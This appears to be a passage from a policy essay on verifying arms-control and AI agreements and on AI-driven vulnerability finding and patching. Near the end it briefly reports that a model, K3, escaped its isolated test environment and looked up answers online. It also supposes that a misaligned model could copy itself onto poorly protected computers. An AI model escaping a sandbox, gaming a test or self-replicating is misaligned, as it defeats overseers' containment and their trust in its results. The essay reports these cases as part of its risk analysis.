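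Seismology then improved, partly because the US paid for a worldwide network of standard instruments. Scientists also got better at telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. When the first waves to arrive are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion.

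In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure a test's size, and the treaty came into force only in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions and provides for 170 seismic stations and other sensors. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which was probably smaller than one kiloton.

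Seismometers made a complete ban on nuclear tests much easier to check, but this wasn't enough to bring one into force. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, partly because of doubts about verification. The US and Russia had stopped testing before they signed the treaty, so we can't credit it with ending their tests.

### Satellites and missile limits

The effect of satellites is easier to see. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the US proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviets rejected the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept them either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads.

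In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which did not provide for inspections. Satellites could already photograph missile silos and submarines, so the agreement limited those instead of the missiles.

This comparison may slightly overstate how much satellites helped. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the US, which was reason enough to refuse. Satellites made an agreement possible, but only on what could be counted in photographs. SALT I did not stop either country from putting more warheads on each missile, and both did.

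### When inspections reveal too much

An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they think it is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements:

- Monitoring must be revealing enough that cheating doesn't pay. This sets a minimum for *d*.
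- Monitoring must not be so revealing that the inspecting country would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum for *d*, because inspections that catch more cheating also tend to expose more secrets.

A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In the example above, the minimum is 50%, and the inspecting country gets 3 by keeping the deal. The figures below are invented too.

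| Monitoring | Chance of detecting cheating | Inspecting country's payoff from exploiting what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 60% | 2 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 4 |

Only visits to declared sites meet both requirements. If those sites held so many other military secrets that exploiting a visit was worth 3.5, no arrangement in the table would meet both.

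In the full model, the countries also bargain over how to divide the benefits of peace. The maximum is then the point beyond which their best alternatives are worth more in total than peace. The inspecting country's alternative is to attack or build up its own forces, and the other country's is to expel the inspectors and arm. If inspections revealed only whether the other country was cheating, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible in the model.

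Inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement may also expose secrets that a government relies on for its security, as they would have in Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the US was trying to have overthrown, so inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have shown his enemies how he was guarded. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

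Technology can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the US proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. American engineers devised a scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. This let inspectors recognise a banned missile while learning little about the permitted one. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

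Soviet politics had changed as well. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorder. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can itself make agreements possible. So the scanner probably helped, but it might have achieved nothing ten years earlier.

### Sensors that find targets

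*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argues that accurate weapons have made hardened silos less safe and that better sensors have made hidden nuclear forces easier to find. If so, the satellites that let governments check treaties can also weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

The danger is greatest for small arsenals. If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, it has a 35% chance of destroying all of ten launchers, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of destroying all of a hundred. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, those chances become 90% and 37%. The outcomes for different launchers may not be independent, though, because one breakthrough in tracking could expose them all.

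Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that other critics say even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. A leader with a 90% chance of destroying every enemy weapon would still face a 10% chance of losing cities. That risk would deter nearly any leader in peacetime, but perhaps not one who expected an attack within the hour.

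Verifying a treaty and planning an attack also require different capabilities from a sensor. A satellite that passes every few days can count missile silos, but an attacker targeting a missile on a truck needs to know where the truck is now. Armed forces will build sensors that can track mobile launchers whether or not anyone signs a treaty, so using existing satellites for verification adds little danger. Funding new satellites to track those launchers continuously could add a lot.

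### Six layers for AI

AI is more like the aircraft of the 1930s than the battleships of that time, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both kinds of use, and that governments don't want to give up the civilian ones. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

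The most detailed plan for finding out comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. Developers would declare their data centres and what they had used them for, and inspectors would check four claims:

1. The declared work really happened as described.
2. It obeyed the rules, for example on safety tests.
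3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no secret data centres.

A cheater will lie about whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors have a 90% chance of exposing a lie about each of the first three claims but only a 30% chance for the fourth, their chance of catching a cheater is about 30%. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

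| Layer | What inspectors examine | Readiness in 2025 | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips' own signed records | Attackers could probably get round them | The chip runs tests on encrypted data |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Both sides vet the devices and restrict what they can send |
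| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, plus re-runs of sampled work | Several technical problems remain unsolved | The re-runs happen on jointly guarded computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Staff report in private on a narrow range of subjects |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Could start soon | Both sides agree the range of questions beforehand |
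| National intelligence | Spies' reports and intercepted messages | Already exists | Each country has to guard its own |

Re-running sampled work is the easiest check to quantify. Suppose a developer divides its record of a training run into 10,000 segments and has falsified 5% of them. Inspectors who repeat 60 random segments have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false, using 0.6% of the original computing. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%. A developer might also invent records that pass the re-run, and nobody yet has a complete defence against this.

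Power meters are less precise. If inspectors can account for a data centre's work only to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. That is already a large project by the plan's definition, and each year better algorithms will let a cheater do more with the same number of chips.

The secrets to protect include the models themselves, which a rival could copy and use. The plan would protect them in much the same way as the missile scanner. Inspectors would supply and run the computers that do the checking, while the developer guarded the room and controlled what left it. Ideally, the only output would be a pass or a fail. A thousand such results contain at most 125 bytes of information, far too little to leak a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up about two trillion bytes. But few secrets are as large as a model, and even a short description of a new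 training method could be valuable.

The verification layers that rely on people work best when cheating requires many accomplices. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. If each accomplice has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 100 accomplices has a 63% chance of exposure, and one with 20 has an 18% chance. As AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people.

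Two independent layers of verification that each catch only 30% of cheaters would together catch 51%, just enough in the first example. But a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview, so the layers may not be independent and the real total may be lower.

### Proposals from 2026

Some recent proposals start with companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any rule to slow AI down, short of switching the chips off, needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise break the rule on computers that nobody was watching. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier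 (Part II)*, the lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) also think that independent auditors could check compliance with limits on the most advanced AI.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss ways to turn shared safety goals into claims each country could check. They say the methods vary in maturity and that both governments and industry would have to help test them. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could provide the verification. A third party could reduce the trade-off between transparency and security if it reported only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that spies had not infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

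### False confidence

A bad test can be worse than none. In the payoff example, suppose A thinks its test would catch cheating 75% of the time, but the true figure is 25% and B knows this. A holds back while B cheats. B's expected payoff is then 4, while A's is 0.25, which is less than the 1 A would get in an open race.

Detection also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. If these are 80% and 50%, a cheater has a 40% chance of facing a response, which is too low to stop cheating in the example.

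The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. This failure is a stronger argument against relying on unchecked promises than against building verification tools.

One hidden AI project may pose less existential risk than two open ones, because it has fewer chips and people to work with. It may pose more if secrecy keeps out anyone who would notice a safety problem. Governments can limit the damage from hidden projects by publishing how often their verification tools fail in trials and by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a violation.

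An agreement would also need a plan for false alarms. A monthly check with a 1% false alarm rate has a 45% chance of wrongly flagging an honest country at least once in five years. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the country for an explanation, and moving on to closer inspections, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only if doubts remain.

### Waiting for better tools

Research on verification could also give governments an excuse to delay limits they could already check. A complete halt to large training runs is easier to verify than a rule about which runs are safe. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blogger who disclaims any expertise argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make a limit less disruptive by letting the data centres start up again, but they are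 not a reason to wait before agreeing one.

The 1963 test ban offers evidence both for and against accepting a simple limit before better verification tools exist. Governments banned the tests they could already detect rather than delay a ban until seismometers improved. But a treaty against underground tests took another 33 years, perhaps partly because the first treaty had removed the fallout that alarmed the public.

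### The seven questions for both kinds of tool

| Question | Seismometers and satellites | Tools for AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Armed forces and earthquake scientists would build many of them anyway | Few people work on them, so a modest grant could matter |
| Benefit | Allow limits on tests and launchers | Could allow rivals to slow down together |
| Partial success | Allow partial limits, such as the 1963 treaty | May achieve little until detection is good enough to deter cheating |
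| Hostile use or abuse | Can help find targets for a first strike | Could leak models or give inspectors too much power |
| Spillover and timing | Better sensors also improve weapons | The promise of better tools may delay simpler limits |
| Behavioural response | Countries build more of whatever the treaty doesn't count | Cheaters move to small or hidden data centres |
| Reversibility | Governments can leave a treaty, but the targeting knowledge remains | Owners can remove the devices, but can't take back a stolen model |

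For AI, the formula's result depends heavily on the delay. Suppose a research programme has a 5% chance of making possible an agreement that removes 2 points of risk, but false confidence cancels 20% of that reduction, and leaks and abuse add 0.2 points. The expected benefit is 0.05 × (1.6 − 0.2) = 0.07 points. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the programme delays a simpler limit, so that dangerous AI arrives two months earlier. Using the earlier figures of 1 point for each lost year of preparation and 0.08 points of other risk avoided, this adds about 0.05 points of risk, so the programme still reduces risk slightly. If AI arrives six months earlier instead, the added risk is about 0.14 points, twice the benefit. All the inputs specific to this programme are invented, but a funder can influence the delay directly by backing the research and a simple limit at the same time.

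## AI for cyber defence

A thief can steal a company's AI models through a flaw in its software, even if the inspectors who check compliance with an AI agreement promise not to copy them. AI can now find and repair such flaws much faster than people can. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and people install repairs far more slowly than AI finds flaws. AI for cyber defence will probably help defenders in the long run, but it could help attackers more over the next few years.

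### How AI finds and repairs flaws

A software flaw is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner doesn't want. For example, a website might require a password to view records on one page but show the same records on another page without one. To find such flaws, an AI system reads the code, guesses where it might go wrong and tests the guess on an isolated copy of the program. It then writes a patch, which is a change to the code that fixes the flaw, and checks that the flaw is gone and the program still works. An attacker needs the same skill to find the flaw, but doesn't have to write a patch that breaks nothing else.

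In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help (*SoK*, 2026). The organisers planted flaws in the code to score the results. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports this as 86% found and 68% patched, based on a total of 63 planted flaws, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses a total of 70, which lowers the final's figures to 77% and 61%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

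The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 more in important software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Repair was less reliable than these totals suggest. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the winning team's system wrote plausible patches for 42 flaws, but only 31 of its patches counted as correct. If about a quarter of the patches that look right are wrong, someone still has to check them.

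### More flaws than people can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

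Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. But by late May the projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

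The backlog then grew. In November the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings from Anthropic, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Later that month Anthropic reported a higher fix rate, with 629 patches for 5,087 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The two counts cover different sets of findings, and outsiders can't easily reconcile them. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June post on his blog Schneier on Security, that Anthropic would not release the details behind its numbers. On either count, projects have fixed only a small share of the findings.

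Companies repair their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. OpenAI also considers patching the new bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). In OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, security engineers check the AI's findings before passing them on, and then help write the patches.

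### From discovery to installation

A patch protects people only once they install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. The table gives an invented example in which a defender finds a flaw on day 0. A website owner is exposed from the day an attack is ready until the day they install the patch.

| Situation | Patch released | Attack ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
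| Attackers learn of the flaw from the patch and need 30 days to use it | 60 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| AI cuts the attackers' 30 days to 2 | 60 | 62 | 100 | 38 |
| AI also gets the patch written 40 days sooner | 20 | 22 | 60 | 38 |
| The owner also installs it within 5 days | 20 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Attackers find the flaw themselves, and the patch and owner are slow | 60 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Attackers find the flaw themselves, and the patch and owner are fast | 20 | 10 | 25 | 15 |

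Writing a patch sooner helps a system's owner if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. It doesn't help if attackers are waiting for the patch to reveal the flaw, because they can then start sooner too. If they would never have found the flaw on their own, the owner would have been safest had the defender not found it either. Attackers are less and less likely to miss a flaw as good tools spread.

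Slow installation of repairs also changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that more searching for flaws by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The next table repeats their ten-flaw example with some repairs installed too late.

| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if every repair is in time | If 80% are in time | If 40% are in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
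| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

If no more than half of the repairs are made in time, improving both sides' tools helps the attacker, however good the tools become.

In practice, defenders were getting slower at patching even before the new models arrived. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as already being used by attackers, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that these data predate the surge in AI bug-hunting.

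Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google's researchers found that in 2018 attackers first used a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch was released, and in 2025 an estimated seven days before (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, so they exaggerate the danger from a typical flaw. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Google's security consultants don't consider AI the direct cause of the breaches in 2025.

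### The PHP flaws

A public case from October 2026 illustrates the race between attackers and defenders to find software flaws. An audit in 2024 had found one of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, but the developers knew of no way to exploit it and feared that a fix would break other software. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes how a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, after AI tools had made the danger clear. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws, which suggests that attackers with similar tools would have found them too.

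The developers needed 71 days to release a patch, and the vulnerability did not stay entirely secret. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempted attacks began on 17 October, four days before the patch. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and another company released the fix early.

Server operators were slow to install the fix. The security firm Bitsight rechecked 9.47 million vulnerable servers after a week and found the fix on 26.2% of those in the US and 3.8% of those in China (EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026)). Many other servers ran versions of PHP so old that the developers no longer patch them.

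Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The first confirmed successful attack came to light around 27 October, on decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract hackers (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Defenders were probably helped in part by luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. If criminals had had a reliable attack on the day of the patch, most servers would have been open to it for at least a week.

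In November Anthropic shortened the time it gives developers to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw, from 90 days to 30 (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). The new limit takes effect in January. It puts pressure on slow developers, but it would have expired nearly six weeks before the PHP patch was ready.

### Giving defenders a head start

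Letting defenders use the best models first is one way to give them an advantage over attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) calls this differential access. It proposes promoting low-risk tools to everyone, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, while giving defenders priority in each case.

AI companies adopted versions of this in 2026. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June and merged its programmes into three levels of access in October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). By then Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). OpenAI gives access to a wider range of vetted defenders and offers them a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which reproduced 85.6% of the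 known flaws in one test, compared with 81.8% for the standard GPT-5.5, according to SecurityWeek.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how restricted access makes AI companies powerful, because they help decide who can defend themselves well. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, the security executive Jaya Baloo argues that restricted access can also widen the gap between rich organisations and everyone else. This objection is partly right. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small hospital benefits too, but only if it installs the update. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology firms, and federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. In October, Anthropic began working with 11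 firms that protect industrial systems, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026).

The head start ends when anyone can download an equally good model. Glasswing began in April, and the Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights (trained parameters) of its Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, so that anyone could run it. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models at hacking, so the head start over open models is probably at least seven months, though it is hard to say how much longer.

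A seven-month head start is long enough to fix a flaw that follows the PHP timetable. If developers take 71 days to write the patch and a typical organisation takes 43 days to install it, the fix is in place in under four months. But seven months is far too short to clear the open-source backlog. Projects patched 629 of Anthropic's 5,087 flaws in about eight months, and at that pace the rest would take nearly five more years. A head start therefore helps most if the companies granting it also pay for repairs.

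### Removing attack material from training

A company that plans to publish its model's weights can't choose who uses them, but it can try to make the model worse at hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%.

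The filter therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. K3 was only a few months old, so if hacking skill grew steadily in between, the filter delayed it by a few weeks. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so attackers could use that instead.

The small effect makes sense if a model can work out much of what it needs from ordinary programming. Removing more material might work better, but it would make the model less useful to defenders, who need to recognise the same flaws. Someone with the weights could also train the missing skill back in. The filter is still cheap, and nobody can recall a published model, so a few weeks' delay may be worth having, especially if DeepSeek and others filter their data too.

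### Outages from hurried patching

Patches can break the systems they are meant to protect, and there are now many more patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking down a company's systems, that company's monthly chance of an outage would have risen from 1.7% to 13%. Testing each patch for longer would lower that chance but give attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

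In mid-November a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials blamed hurried patching for only the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some NSA systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching that followed the PHP alert (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

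According to Stanciuc, three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed that week's outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. That may be true of the banks, but JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug. The FAA outage, which stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, had no reported connection to patching.

### How much does this matter for existential risk?

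Most cyberattacks cost money or expose private data but do not threaten humanity's future. Theft of an advanced AI model is probably the most important exception. A thief could run the model without its maker's safeguards and train it further. The theft could also wipe out a careful developer's lead. If that developer would have used a six-month lead for safety work, the theft would add about 0.5 points of risk at McAleese's rate of 1 point a year.

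Better software would prevent only some thefts. Kutscher reports that in 2025 attackers got in through a software flaw in 32% of the intrusions that Google's consultants investigated. In other cases they tricked staff over the phone or bought access from other criminals. A thief who finds the software secure can use these methods instead.

Cyberattacks on power grids or water supplies could kill many people, but engineers would usually restore service in days or weeks. Such an attack would probably have to set off something worse to cause an existential catastrophe, for example by making a nuclear-armed state think that an enemy was disabling its warning systems before a first strike. This is possible but looks much less likely than the theft of an AI model.

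An AI acting without authorisation could also exploit software flaws. In August Moonshot's K3 escaped from the isolated environment where it was taking a test and looked up the answers online. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. A model with that skill and bad goals might copy itself onto badly protected computers. Fixing flaws beforehand would make this harder, though perhaps not for an AI that is much better at finding flaws than the models defenders used. Training AI to find flaws also gives it the skill it would need to escape.

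### Does defensive work speed up AI?

Work on AI for cyber defence probably speeds up AI in general only slightly. On the test above, OpenAI's specialised model beat its standard one by less than four points, which suggests that most of the skill comes from general programming ability, which AI companies are improving anyway. DARPA's contestants built their systems around existing language models, and the final round used only $359,000 of computing.

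Cyber defence work inside AI companies could speed up AI development more than a grant to help a volunteer project install patches, which provides neither training material nor money for new models. A computer can automatically check whether a model has found a real flaw, so finding flaws is good training for reasoning and programming. Security customers also bring in money for the next model.

### The seven questions for the short and the long term

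| Question | Next few years | Once AI checks most code before release |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Large companies already search their own code, so a grant adds most in neglected software | Software makers would probably do this anyway |
| Benefit | Protects people who install patches quickly | Could leave few flaws for anyone to find |
| Partial success | A known flaw without an installed patch can be worse than an unknown one | Each program is safer from the day of its release |
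| Hostile use or abuse | Attackers use similar models and learn from patches | Attackers gain less, but AI companies may control the best tools |
| Spillover and timing | Security work brings AI companies some training material and money | General progress in AI probably matters much more |
| Behavioural response | Owners hurry and cause outages, while attackers turn to tricking staff | Owners may trust software enough to connect more power stations to the internet |
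| Reversibility | Owners can remove a bad patch, but nobody can recall an open model | Society may be unable to manage without AI to maintain its software |

Old equipment could delay the long term for decades, because factories and hospitals keep machines whose makers no longer write patches.

The formula can help funders choose which work to support in the meantime. The numbers in the table below are invented, except for the 0.5 points, which come from the estimate for a stolen model. Each grant has a 10% chance of making the difference, people's reactions cancel 20% of the benefit, and spillover is small enough to ignore.

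| Grant | Risk removed (*B*) | Risk from misuse (*M*) | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI companies' models from theft | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.035 |
| Finding more flaws in volunteer projects | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.002 |
| Writing and installing patches for those projects | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

The second grant does a little harm because attackers learn of flaws that the volunteers have no time to fix. The same money spent on patches does a little good, and protecting the models does more than ten times as much good.
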